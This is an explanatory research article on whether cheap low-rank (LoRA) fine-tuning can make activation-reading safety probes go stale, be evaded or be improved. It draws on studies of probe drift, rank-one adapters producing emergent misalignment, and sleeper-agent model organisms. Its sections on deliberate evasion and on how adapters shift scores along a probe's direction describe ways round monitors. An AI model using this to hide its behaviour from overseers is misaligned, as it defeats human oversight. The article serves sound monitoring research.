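# Can cheap low-rank fine-tuning hide or expose behaviour from monitors that read a model's activations?

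## What are activation monitors and low-rank updates?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds. An activation monitor is a small classifier that reads the numbers the network computes while producing each token, called its activations, and flags a particular kind of unwanted input or output, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer in which the model deceives its user. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both put such monitors on commercial models, mainly because the monitors cost little to run.

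A developer fits a monitor to one set of weights, but anyone who has those weights can then change them, and doing so now takes little computing power. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, trains a small correction and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a modest model, one rented graphics processor is enough. A hospital might use LoRA to teach a model the style of its discharge letters, and a hobbyist might use it to remove the model's refusals. The monitor still applies the formula fitted to the original network. That formula may keep working or may fail without any visible sign, and someone who trains the correction with the monitor in mind might be able to bring about either result.

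### From activations to a score

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass text through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. Most probes read the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads and then adds its result to. In a model of width 4096, this vector has 4096 entries. After the last layer, the model converts it into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is the natural place for a probe to read because it carries the results of earlier layers to later ones.

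A linear probe taps it in about the simplest way there is. Write h for the activation. The probe consists of a list of numbers w, as long as h, and a constant b, and its score is

s = w·h + b

To compute the score, one multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w, sums the products and adds b. In a two-entry example with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, an activation of (1, 0.4) scores 2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.1, and an activation of (0.2, 0.9) scores 0.4 − 0.9 − 0.5 = −1. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far h lies along it. Moving h at right angles to w does not change the score.

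*Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard way to find w, which is to collect labelled examples, run them through the language model, save the activations from one layer, and fit a logistic regression, the usual statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. This leaves the language model unchanged. Labelling the examples takes the most work. One test in the paper, on a version of ChatGPT, used 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for violence, harassment and other restricted content.

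A monitor scores each token in a message and then has to pool those scores into one. It can average them, take the last, or take the largest. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of pooling method can determine whether a monitor works at all. The Google DeepMind group built probes to catch prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks, and tested them on attacks inside very long stretches of harmless code. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, because the many harmless tokens outweighed the few alarming ones. Taking the peak of a running average instead cut the misses to under 2%, but the probe then flagged nearly 14% of harmless long prompts. The group's final design uses learned weights to average the scores within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest window's score. It missed 3%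 of the attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts.

Finally, the monitor flags a message if its pooled score exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold requires deciding which errors are worse. Kramár and colleagues chose the value that minimised a weighted sum of errors on a separate set of examples. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. The large weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic makes sense because attacks are rare. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages raises about 100 false alarms for every attack it could catch.

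An activation monitor consists of one or more probes, a pooling rule and a threshold. A developer tunes all of these on one model's activations, so a change to the model can make any of them work less well.

### Two ways to grade a probe

Researchers most often report a probe's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Anthropic reported AUCs above 0.99 for linear probes on its "sleeper agents", models it had deliberately trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. Researchers call models with a planted fault of this kind "model organisms" and use them to test detection methods. Anthropic trained the probes on pairs of generic sentences that contained neither the trigger nor the misbehaviour. In each pair, a question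 about whether the model was doing something dangerous was answered "yes" in one case and "no" in the other.

The other common metric is recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of bad cases the monitor catches when its threshold flags one in a hundred harmless cases. This is closer to what an operator cares about than AUC, and a monitor with a high AUC can still have low recall at this threshold.

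A developer who chooses a probe by AUC can end up with one that catches fewer harmful messages at a low false-alarm rate. Suppose two probes are tested on 1,000 harmless messages and 100 harmful ones. Probe A gives every harmful message a score of 0.7. It scores 950 of the harmless messages below 0.7 and the other 50, perhaps crime fiction, between 0.8 and 0.9. The harmful message scores higher in 95,000 of the 100,000 possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message, so the AUC is 0.95. But if the developer allows only ten false alarms, or 1% of the harmless messages, the threshold must be above 0.8, and recall is zero. Probe B scores 80 of the harmful messages above every harmless one and the other 20 below every harmless one. Its AUC is only 0.80, but it catches 80 of the 100 harmful messages at the same 1% limit.

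In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic measured the area under the curve (AUC) only for false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, on a logarithmic scale. They considered ordinary AUC unreliable at low false-positive rates and recall at a single rate too noisy. In a test set with 200 harmless messages, for example, a 1% false-positive rate corresponds to two messages, so one odd example can move the threshold a long way.

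AUC and recall at 1% false positives, as testers usually compute them, don't show whether a monitor's old threshold still works. Suppose fine-tuning raises every score by 0.3. The ranking stays the same, so AUC doesn't change, and neither does recall at 1% false positives if the tester computes a new threshold. But a deployed monitor that kept its old threshold would start flagging many harmless messages. If every score fell by 0.3 instead, it would flag very little. To interpret results on fine-tuned models, readers therefore need to know whether the tester reset the threshold first.

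### Low-rank adaptation

Most of a transformer's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W takes in a vector and gives out another, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every entry of W. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA in 2021 as a cheaper route. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product serves as a correction:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is a 4096 × 4096 matrix, A is r × 4096 and B is 4096 × r. A reduces the input vector to r numbers, and B maps them back to a vector of 4096 numbers. The rank, r, is the maximum number of independent directions the correction can write to at that place in the model. The user picks the constant α before training to scale the correction, and dividing by r keeps the correction's size roughly comparable across ranks. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base checkpoint, meaning the weights before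 fine-tuning.

A low-rank update trains far fewer numbers than the full matrix holds. The full 4096 × 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 each, or 131,072 together, which is 0.78% of the full matrix. At rank 1 they have 8,192 together, or about 0.05%. A user who adapts two such matrices in each of 32 layers at rank 16 trains about 8.4 million numbers, roughly 0.1% of an eight-billion-parameter model. Training also takes less memory, because the usual algorithm stores two extra numbers for every one it adjusts.

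The 0.78% figure reflects only how many numbers are trained, so it doesn't measure how much the model changes. Those numbers can grow to any size, and the correction acts on every token that passes through the matrix. The reason such a low-rank change can move a probe's score is geometric.

The trained correction is called an adapter. Its owner can store it as a separate file, a few megabytes beside a model of many gigabytes, and load it when needed. A company that serves many customers from one model may keep a single copy of the base weights and switch adapters between requests, so a single monitor has to work on what are in effect many different models. The owner can also merge the adapter into the model by doing the addition once, storing W' in place of W, and discarding B and A. The merged model has the same shape and size as the base checkpoint and runs at the same speed. It computes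 the same activations as the base plus adapter, apart from rounding, so a probe works the same way on both. Someone who downloads the merged model can't tell from the file's layout that an adapter was ever used.

### Why developers use probes

An alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the text and judges it. This second model doesn't need access to activations and handles unfamiliar material better, but it has to process every token again. A probe reuses activations the first model has already computed. For an activation with 4096 entries, a probe takes 4096 multiplications per token, while multiplying that activation by one of the model's 4096 by 4096 matrices takes 16.8 million.

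In 2025, Cunningham and colleagues compared how well probes and separate classifiers of several sizes detect harmful prompts. They trained both on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which tried to extract information about biological weapons, and tested them on attacks that included real attempts by hired attackers. A probe that followed a running average of its scores did about as well as a separate classifier that used 2% of the main model's computation. They give 0.1% as an illustrative figure for the probe's computation, because the true figure would disclose confidential details of the model. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier, which used 0.6%. The attackers had aimed at other defences, so these results are little evidence of how well a probe would detect someone trying to evade it.

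By 2026, Google DeepMind had deployed probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, informed by the work of Kramár and colleagues. The best probes in that work were nearly as accurate as a prompted Gemini model and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing the uncertain 8% of cases to such a model gave a lower error than either method alone, though the error bars were wide.

Anthropic uses much the same arrangement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe on the activations of all layers scores every exchange as the model writes, and a second language model examines only the exchanges with suspicious scores. During a one-month trial on live traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second model,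 and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates the added computation at roughly 1% for traffic to another model, Claude Opus 4.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also found that the probe's judgements correlated less with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' did with each other, so combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than using either alone. Anthropic argued that an attacker may trick a model's output, but "it's much harder to manipulate its internal representations". The evidence for this is considerable, since some 198,000 attempts by hired attackers turned up only one serious weakness. But those attackers could only type prompts. The trial did not test attackers who can retrain the model, which gives them far more direct control over its internal representations.

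Developers also have a growing reason to monitor activations. Many of them monitor the reasoning that models write before answering. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, as models solve harder problems without written reasoning and gain more control over what they write. OpenAI researchers expect such monitoring to become harder as models become more capable (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026).

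### What an update can do to a monitor

A monitor's readings can change after fine-tuning for four different reasons. To tell them apart, a tester needs both a frozen probe, which was fitted to the base checkpoint and left unchanged, and a refitted probe, which is trained afresh on the fine-tuned model's activations. The tester also has to check the model's behaviour, because a monitor should stop raising alarms if the model has stopped misbehaving.

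The mildest failure is a stale monitor, a frozen monitor that has lost accuracy because the model has changed. This can happen without anyone intending it. A stale monitor can produce both false alarms and misses, and refitting the probe or resetting the threshold fixes it. If a frozen probe's AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.75 and a refitted probe gets back to 0.95, the activations still contain the information, but the frozen probe no longer matches how they encode it.

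Evasion is narrower and more serious. The behaviour remains, but the monitor's score no longer shows it. When a stale monitor happens to miss bad cases, that is, in a sense, accidental evasion. Deliberate evasion is more worrying, because somebody trains the model so that the monitor misses exactly the cases it is meant to catch while everything else looks normal. A refitted probe may still find the behaviour, but somebody would need labelled examples from the changed model and a reason to look.

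Erasure means that the information can no longer be read from the activations, even by a refitted probe. One failed probe cannot establish this, because a non-linear probe, a linear probe at another layer, or the same probe trained on more data might have succeeded. Erasure also cannot be complete while the behaviour persists, because a model computes its output from its activations. If it responds differently in two situations, its activations must differ somewhere. An update can still remove the difference from the layer that the monitor reads, or put it in a form that a given type of probe cannot detect.

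Finally, an update can make a behaviour easier for a monitor to detect. Suppose a probe on the base checkpoint separates honest from deceptive answers with an AUC of 0.80, and after fine-tuning a refitted probe reaches 0.95 on the same test while the model answers much as before. The training has then moved the two kinds of activation further apart along some direction, or reduced the scatter within each kind. A developer who controls the fine-tuning could train for this, using the same few million trainable parameters that could be used to evade a monitor.

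## How can so small an update change what a probe reads?

A linear probe's score changes only when activations move along w, so an update with very few parameters can change it a good deal. The effect on a monitor depends on the direction in which an adapter changes the activations and the inputs on which it does so. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives the effect of both.

### The change in the score

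Suppose the adapted matrix writes straight into the residual stream at the layer the probe reads. Each layer of a transformer has two matrices that do this. One is the last matrix of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the other is the last matrix of the MLP block, a small network that processes each token by itself. Let x be the matrix's input. The adapter adds (α/r)BAx to the matrix's output, and so to the activation h. Because the probe's formula is linear, the score changes by

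Δs = (α/r) w·(BAx)

At rank 1, B is a single column, which we can call u, and A is a single row, v. The change then splits into a product of ordinary numbers:

Δs = α (w·u)(v·x)

The factor w·u measures how far the adapter's output direction lies along the probe's direction, and it is fixed after training. The factor v·x varies from token to token and sets the strength and sign of the adapter's effect. Like a linear probe without a constant term, v·x is a dot product with the matrix's input. A rank-r adapter contributes the sum of r such products of the two factors.

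The two-entry probe from earlier, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, gave the activation (1, 0.4) a score of 1.1. Let α = 1 and v·x = 0.5. If u = (1, 0), then w·u = 2 and the score rises by 1, to 2.1. If u = (−1, 0), it falls to 0.1. If u = (1, 2), then w·u = 0 and the score stays at 1.1, even though the activation moves to (1.5, 1.4), more than twice as far as in the other two cases.

A monitor depends more on the gap between harmful and harmless scores than on any one score. If x₁ is the average input on harmful text and x₀ is the average on harmless text, a rank-one adapter αuvᵀ changes the average gap along the probe direction w by α(w·u)(v·(x₁ − x₀)). When this number is positive, the two kinds of text move apart along w, and when it is negative they move closer together. If v·x is about the same for all text, every score shifts by about the same amount and the gap barely changes. Either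 sign is possible, so an update of the same size and form can make a behaviour harder or easier to read.

When an adapter is trained without regard to the probe, little of the change it makes to a wide model's activations is likely to lie along the probe's direction, w. Two random directions in a space of 4096 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, which is within a degree of perpendicular. But fine-tuning can move activations so far that even a small share of the movement may be enough to change the probe's reading. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained rank-16 adapters on Mistral-7B, an open-weight model. They measured how far the average activation on harmless prompts moved, and at what angle to the direction of a probe for harmful requests.

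After 25 training steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset meant to make models safer, the average activation had moved at 87.7° to the probe's direction. After 25 steps on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, the angle was 90.1°. Both movements were nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction, but the safety training moved the average activation roughly 50 times as far along that direction, even though its total movement was less than twice as long. With the old threshold, the share of harmful prompts that the probe flagged rose by 27 percentage points after the safety training and by 4 after Alpaca. Each adapter came from a single training run, so the exact figures could change with another seed, but the comparison still shows that an update needs little alignment with the probe's direction to change what the probe reads.

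### Many adapters and later layers

Rank limits the change to each module, but users normally adapt many modules. If a user adapts both matrices that write to the residual stream in each of 32 layers at rank 16, the adapters can write along up to 2 × 32 × 16 = 1,024 directions by the last layer, a quarter of a 4096-dimensional space. Even at rank 1, they can write along up to 64 directions. The direct effect on a probe halfway through the layers is the sum of the contributions from every adapted matrix before it, and contributions too small to matter individually can add up or cancel.

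The sum also leaves out how later layers respond to the change. Once an early adapter changes the residual stream by a vector δ, every later layer receives the changed stream as input. A frozen matrix W that gave Wh now gives Wh + Wδ, and Wδ may lie outside the directions the adapter itself can write to. Attention and the other non-linear steps between matrices change the result further, so doubling the adapter's output need not double its effect on the score. Some adapters have only indirect effects. An adapter on the attention block's query matrix, for instance, changes which earlier tokens the model draws on, and this change reaches the residual stream only through other matrices.

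These indirect effects can be large. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) describes a model with rank-one adapters spread over many modules. The researchers switched them off one at a time and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. On average, switching off an adapter on a "gate" matrix caused the largest change. A gate matrix controls how strongly signals pass through the MLP block but doesn't write to the residual stream, so it makes no direct contribution in the formula for Δs. The adapters also depended on one another. With all the MLP adapters off and the attention adapters on, the model did worse on one of three benchmarks than with no adapters.

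The derivation is exact for an adapter that writes at the probed layer, provided x is the input the matrix actually receives. For a probe at a later layer, the only way to find the effect is to run the changed model and look at the scores.

### Shift, rotation and collapse

An update can disturb a linear probe in a few recognisable ways, whatever route it takes. A hypothetical probe gives harmless messages an average score of 0 and harmful ones an average of 2. The scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives the probe an AUC of 0.998. With a threshold of 1, it catches 97.7% of harmful messages and flags 2.3% of harmless ones.

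If an update lowers every score by the same amount, 1.5 (a common shift), the harmless average becomes −1.5 and the harmful average 0.5. Every message keeps its rank, so the AUC is still 0.998, but the monitor catches only 16% of harmful messages because their average score is now below the threshold. Moving the threshold down to −0.5 restores the original performance without retraining the probe.

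Shifts of roughly this kind happen in practice. Shire and Kim fitted a probe to one version of Mistral's instruction-tuned model and applied it to the next. With the threshold unchanged, the probe caught 37% of harmful prompts, down from 74%, while the AUC only fell from 0.978 to 0.973. Between the original Mistral-7B and its instruction-tuned version, the scores moved the other way, and the false-positive rate rose from 1% to 15% while the AUC fell by less than 0.006. Both comparisons involved full releases by the developer rather than LoRA updates, but the arithmetic is the same.

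Real updates also tend to stretch or squeeze the scores as they move them. Across 63 comparisons, the change in the average score of harmless prompts accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 73% of cases. Including the change in spread raised this to 90%. The calculation used scores measured after the update, so it explains the failures but couldn't have forecast them.

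A rotation is a different kind of change, and showing it takes a second dimension. Suppose the harmless messages are centred on (0, 0) and the harmful ones on (2, 0), with the same scatter in every direction, and the probe reads the first coordinate. An update then moves the harmful messages to (0, 2). The frozen probe now gives both groups an average score of 0, so its AUC drops to 0.5 and a new threshold won't help. But a refitted probe that reads the second coordinate gets back to 0.998, because the two groups are as far apart as before.

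Smaller rotations reduce the AUC less than one might expect. If the harmful group rotates by 30°, the gap along the old direction shrinks from 2 to 1.73 and the AUC falls only to 0.993. At 60° the AUC is still 0.92, although half of the harmful messages now miss the old threshold. An update can also turn the line joining the two groups without changing the frozen probe's scores. If the harmful group moves from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), the line turns by 30°, but every message keeps its score because the update adds a difference at right angles to w and leaves the difference along w unchanged.

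Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found much the same in real models. The study compared four base models with two successors each, the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. In the successors, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt had turned by 17° to 35°. But when Tsatsos applied the base model's probe unchanged, its AUC changed by at most 0.03 on the main test, and the largest changes were mostly increases. The turn wasn't specific to safety, since 38 directions built from unrelated labels turned by comparable amounts after training on the stronger model's reasoning. None of these successors was a LoRA fine-tune, so the angles may be different for LoRA, but an angle between old and new directions still can't by itself show that a probe has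 failed.

The third possibility is a collapse, in which the update brings the two groups together at the probed layer. If harmful and harmless messages both scatter around (0, 0), no linear probe can separate them, whether it is frozen or refitted. The activations may still contain the information in a form that linear probes can't use. Suppose the harmful messages gather at (0, 0), half of the harmless ones at (2, 0) and the other half at (−2, 0). No weighted sum of the coordinates ranks the harmful messages above the harmless ones on average, but a non-linear rule that flags anything near (0, 0) works well.

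Here is what a tester would measure in the worked examples:

| Case | AUC of the frozen probe | Harmful messages caught at the old threshold | AUC of a refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.998 | 98% | 0.998 |
| Shift of −1.5 | 0.998 | 16% | 0.998 |
| Rotation of 90° | 0.5 | 2% | 0.998 |
| Collapse | 0.5 | 2% | 0.5 |

A tester can use the frozen probe's AUC to tell a shift from a rotation or a collapse, but needs to refit the probe to tell a rotation from a collapse. The deployed monitor misses harmful messages in all three cases, so counting how many it catches doesn't show which repair to try.

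Ordinary updates seem to produce shifts and rotations far more often than collapses. When Shire and Kim refitted their probes on the updated models, including several rank-16 LoRA models, the typical AUC was as high as before. Duan (2026) similarly found in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* that refitted probes recovered most of the accuracy that frozen probes had lost. Neither study used fine-tuning that targeted the probe, which could have a different effect.

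### Do adapters write in directions of their own?

Tools built on the base model might miss what a LoRA adapter adds if the adapter tends to write in directions that the base model hardly uses. Prasanth K (2026), in *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, uses sparse autoencoders to argue that this happens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, usually called features, and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them. Researchers use these dictionaries because a feature often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a tone.

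Prasanth K studied Google's open-weight model Gemma-2-9B, for which the company had already published sparse autoencoders. Prasanth K trained four adapters on the same 10,000 Alpaca examples, varying only the rank (4, 8, 16 or 32), then ran the same text through the base model and each adapted model and took the difference between their activations at six layers. This difference isolates the adapter's effect, including changes in later layers caused by changes in earlier ones. The differences grew with depth and were 15 to 18 times as long at layer 38 as at layer 5. Prasanth K then trained 24 new sparse autoencoders on the differences, one for each combination of rank and layer, and compared their dictionaries with Google's.

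One comparison measured the principal angles between the subspaces spanned by each dictionary's 256 main directions. The first principal angle is between the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and each later angle is between the next closest pair at right angles to the earlier ones. The average angle was about 74°, and it stayed between 72° and 75° at every rank and layer reported. Google's autoencoders rebuilt the differences with an error 1.1 to 2.5 times the size of the signal, which is worse than guessing zero every time. The new autoencoders cut the error by 46% to 86% on text they had not been trained on. Prasanth K concludes that adapters work in a partly separate space and that safety audits with base-model tools may have a blind spot.

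The angles give little support for this. Two random 256-dimensional subspaces of a 3,584-dimensional space, the width of this model, already meet at about 77° on average, so 74° is slightly closer than chance. The other geometric result is also close to chance. For each new feature, Prasanth K looked for the most similar of Google's 16,384 features and found an average cosine of 0.071, which the paper compares with an expected value near zero. That value is right for a single random pair, but the best match among 16,384 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.067. A useful baseline would be the similarity between two autoencoders trained separately on the same base model, which the paper lists as missing.

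The reconstruction errors are harder to dismiss, but they have a more ordinary explanation. Google trained its autoencoders to reconstruct whole activations, so the difference between two activations is an unfamiliar input. A fairer test gives the original autoencoder the changed model's whole activations. Tsatsos describes such a test from 2024 by Kissane and colleagues. An autoencoder trained on the base Mistral-7B preserved 98.85% of the chat version's ability to predict text, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat version itself. But on a smaller Gemma model, the base model's autoencoder did poorly.

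The study is also the work of a single researcher, who used one training dataset and one random seed. The adapted models gave the same outputs as the base model on the test prompts, so the study could not link the new directions to any change in behaviour. Its method is still useful, and its hypothesis could be tested on adapters that do change a model's behaviour.

A frozen probe could keep working even if the hypothesis is right. An adapter that writes at right angles to w leaves the direct part of the score unchanged, so the probe would still detect whatever it detected before. But it could miss a new kind of bad behaviour that shows up only in the new directions, where w has no weight.

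### What does rank decide?

Rank limits how many directions an adapter can write to, but not how far it can move activations along them. In Prasanth K's experiment, the activations at layer 38 moved nearly the same distance at rank 4 as at rank 32.

Changing one direction per module can be enough to alter behaviour substantially. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that rank 1, applied to the MLP blocks of a 14-billion-parameter model, did as well as any higher rank at making the model safe while preserving its reasoning. The researchers cite earlier evidence that a single direction in the activations can control whether a model refuses a request. If so, a rank-one adapter needs only to push activations along that direction. Even very low-rank updates may therefore affect a probe, since a direction that controls a safety behaviour is also a natural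 one for a probe to read.

The same holds for harmful training. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a rank-one adapter can produce this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In the same year, Soligo and colleagues took a direction from such a fine-tuned model, steered the original model with it, and removed it from that fine-tuned model and two related ones. An adapter can have the lowest possible rank and still make a very large change, because its output can be scaled up. In the minimal set-up described in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which retests the finding, the single rank-one adapter has α = 256, so the model multiplies the adapter's output by 256. In the paper's rank-32 set-up, α is 64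 and α/r is 2.

The most direct evidence on rank comes from *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure-code examples both at several ranks and with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight. Each model then answered general questions unrelated to the training task, and the smallest update produced the most misaligned answers. The share of answers that were both coherent and misaligned was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32, 1.3% at rank 64 and about 0.3% under full fine-tuning.

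Drake and Eberstadt argue that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training instead strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model already contains. To look for this persona, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Measuring activations along the resulting direction is the same operation as scoring them with a linear probe. The rank-one adapter moved activations towards the misaligned end, with a cosine of 0.17. The cosine fell to 0.05 at rank 64, and full fine-tuning moved activations the other way, with a cosine of −0.10. A probe built on this direction would therefore have given higher scores after the rank-one update and lower scores after full fine-tuning, though both used the same training examples.

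These results should be read with caution. On a second set of answers, collected independently, all the movements were negative, although full fine-tuning still had the lowest value. Each rank had only one training run. The higher-rank adapters also fitted the training data more closely, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to rank and amount of training together. The pattern did not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of the model. Full fine-tuning is also not safe in general, since full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned.

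Low-rank and full fine-tuning also leave different traces in the weights. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared the strongest pieces before and after training. Full fine-tuning made small adjustments to the existing pieces. LoRA added strong new pieces, which the researchers named "intruder dimensions", whose output directions resembled none of the old ones. In LLaMA2-7B these appeared at ranks up to 256 and were absent at rank 2048, where LoRA behaved much like full fine-tuning. Higher learning rates also produced more intruders, and when α stayed at 8 instead of growing with the rank, intruders appeared at every rank tested in a smaller model. They might help an auditor recognise that someone has merged an adapter into a model.

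An intruder dimension is new to the matrix, but it lies within the space the model already used, because the original output directions together span every possible direction. It is a blend of many of those directions, with only a little of each. The probe's direction w may well be a blend too, so we can't tell from an intruder alone whether a probe's score will change. Shuttleworth and colleagues did not test probes.

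In a model fine-tuned on mathematics, they shrank the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the damage that fine-tuning had done to the model's other abilities, and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. So the part of an adapter that disturbs the original model most may contribute little to performance on the new task. Perhaps some of the disturbance to probes is a similar by-product, which a developer could remove without losing the benefit of the fine-tuning.

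A search found no studies that vary rank while measuring how well a safety probe works. Duan used rank 16 for every adapter, and so did Shire and Kim in their ordinary fine-tunes. Drake and Eberstadt varied rank but measured movement along a direction, not a monitor's accuracy. Either a higher or a lower rank could plausibly affect a probe more. A higher rank gives an adapter more directions to write to, and so more chances to disturb w. A lower rank may force training to reuse a direction that already controls the behaviour, and a probe for that behaviour probably reads something close to that direction.

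## Do monitors keep working after ordinary fine-tuning?

Most people fine-tune a model for reasons unrelated to its monitor, such as making it follow instructions better, refuse unsafe requests more reliably or learn a specialist vocabulary. Published evidence is mixed on whether a frozen probe still works after such training. Duan found that LoRA noticeably damaged more than two in five of the probes tested, while several other studies moved probes from one version of a model to the next with almost no loss.

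### A benchmark of stale monitors

Duan trained linear probes on two open-weight chat models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-it and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One of the four monitors detected harmful requests, another detected personal information, and a third distinguished high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones. The fourth, which Duan calls refusal-compliance, distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that sound alarming, such as how to kill a Python process. Each monitor had up to 1,000 labelled examples, 70% of which were used for training. The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at six layers. Duan trained five copies of each probe on different subsets of the training examples.

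Duan then updated the models in 12 ways and ran the frozen probes on the updated versions. Five updates only quantized the model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. Three added rank-16 LoRA adapters, one trained on general instructions, one on refusing unsafe requests, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those same adapters into the model's weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on top of a quantized model, with safety data. Each combination of model, monitor, update, layer and probe copy was one test case, or "cell". Three of the quantization methods had no public version for Gemma, which left 2,520 of the planned 2,880 cells.

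Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for failure: a fall in AUC of 0.05 or more (a "big drop") and a final AUC below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable. Every probe started at 0.75 or higher.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression alone | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006, depending on the method | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
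| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Unlike fine-tuning, compression aims to keep a model's outputs the same, and it seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too. The contrast holds for any cut-off from 0.03 to 0.07, with compression staying below 7% and every LoRA-type update above 35%. Almost exactly the same cells failed with and without merging, as one would expect from the arithmetic.

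The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight training runs, four for each model, so the evidence is narrower than that number suggests. The rest of the count comes from probe copies, layers and merging. Duan did retrain the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by at most 0.024, so that result did not depend much on the seed. The comparison between LoRA and QLoRA is weaker because the QLoRA row contains only safety training, while the LoRA row averages over three kinds of training data. QLoRA's higher failure rate might therefore come from the safety data and not from training on a compressed model.

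### Privacy probes fail most and refusal probes least

The privacy monitor had a big drop in 57% of its cells, the harmfulness monitor in 36%, the high-stakes monitor in 21% and the refusal monitor in 8%. These rates include the compression cells, which almost never had a big drop (only 16 across all four monitors). For the fine-tuning cells alone, the rate must be at least 82% for the privacy monitor and at most 12% for the refusal monitor.

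Some of this spread arises because AUC is compressed near 1. The median privacy probe started at 0.848 and the median refusal probe at 0.993. If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, a fall of 0.05 removes 19% of the distance between the classes for the privacy probe and 35% for the refusal probe, so a privacy probe crosses that cut-off much more easily. Privacy probes still lost more when the change is measured by distance. Their median AUC change of −0.089 corresponds to losing roughly 31% of the distance, compared with 8% for the refusal probes' median change of −0.005.

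Duan suggests that the presence of personal information is a narrow property, close to the surface of the text. The model may represent it along directions where activations vary little, which fine-tuning could displace more easily than a broad direction like harmfulness. One of the three adapters also trained the models to handle personal information differently, so some of the damage may come from changing what the probe reads. But training on the behaviour a monitor tracks doesn't always damage the monitor, since the safety adapter left the refusal monitor comparatively stable. The study didn't examine which directions moved, so both explanations are guesses.

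An operator might see worse results than these AUC figures suggest. For the high-stakes monitor, the median fall in AUC was only 0.014, but recall at 1% false positives fell by a median of 12 percentage points. (The test set had only about 150 harmless examples, so the recall of any single probe is very noisy.)

All four monitors classify prompts. In a smaller check of 12 cells, Duan compared them with probes that read the model's response. The response probes lost 0.082 of AUC, compared with 0.030 for the prompt monitors. The sample is small, but the result matters because a monitor for deception has to read what the model writes, and the benchmark doesn't include a deception monitor.

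### Has the information gone?

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether the frozen probes were only outdated. The median refitted probe recovered 98.1% of the AUC that the frozen one had lost. In most cases, then, the monitor was outdated because the representation had drifted, and a linear probe could still read the information. This makes sense for monitors of prompts, because a model that has learned to rewrite personal information still needs to recognise it.

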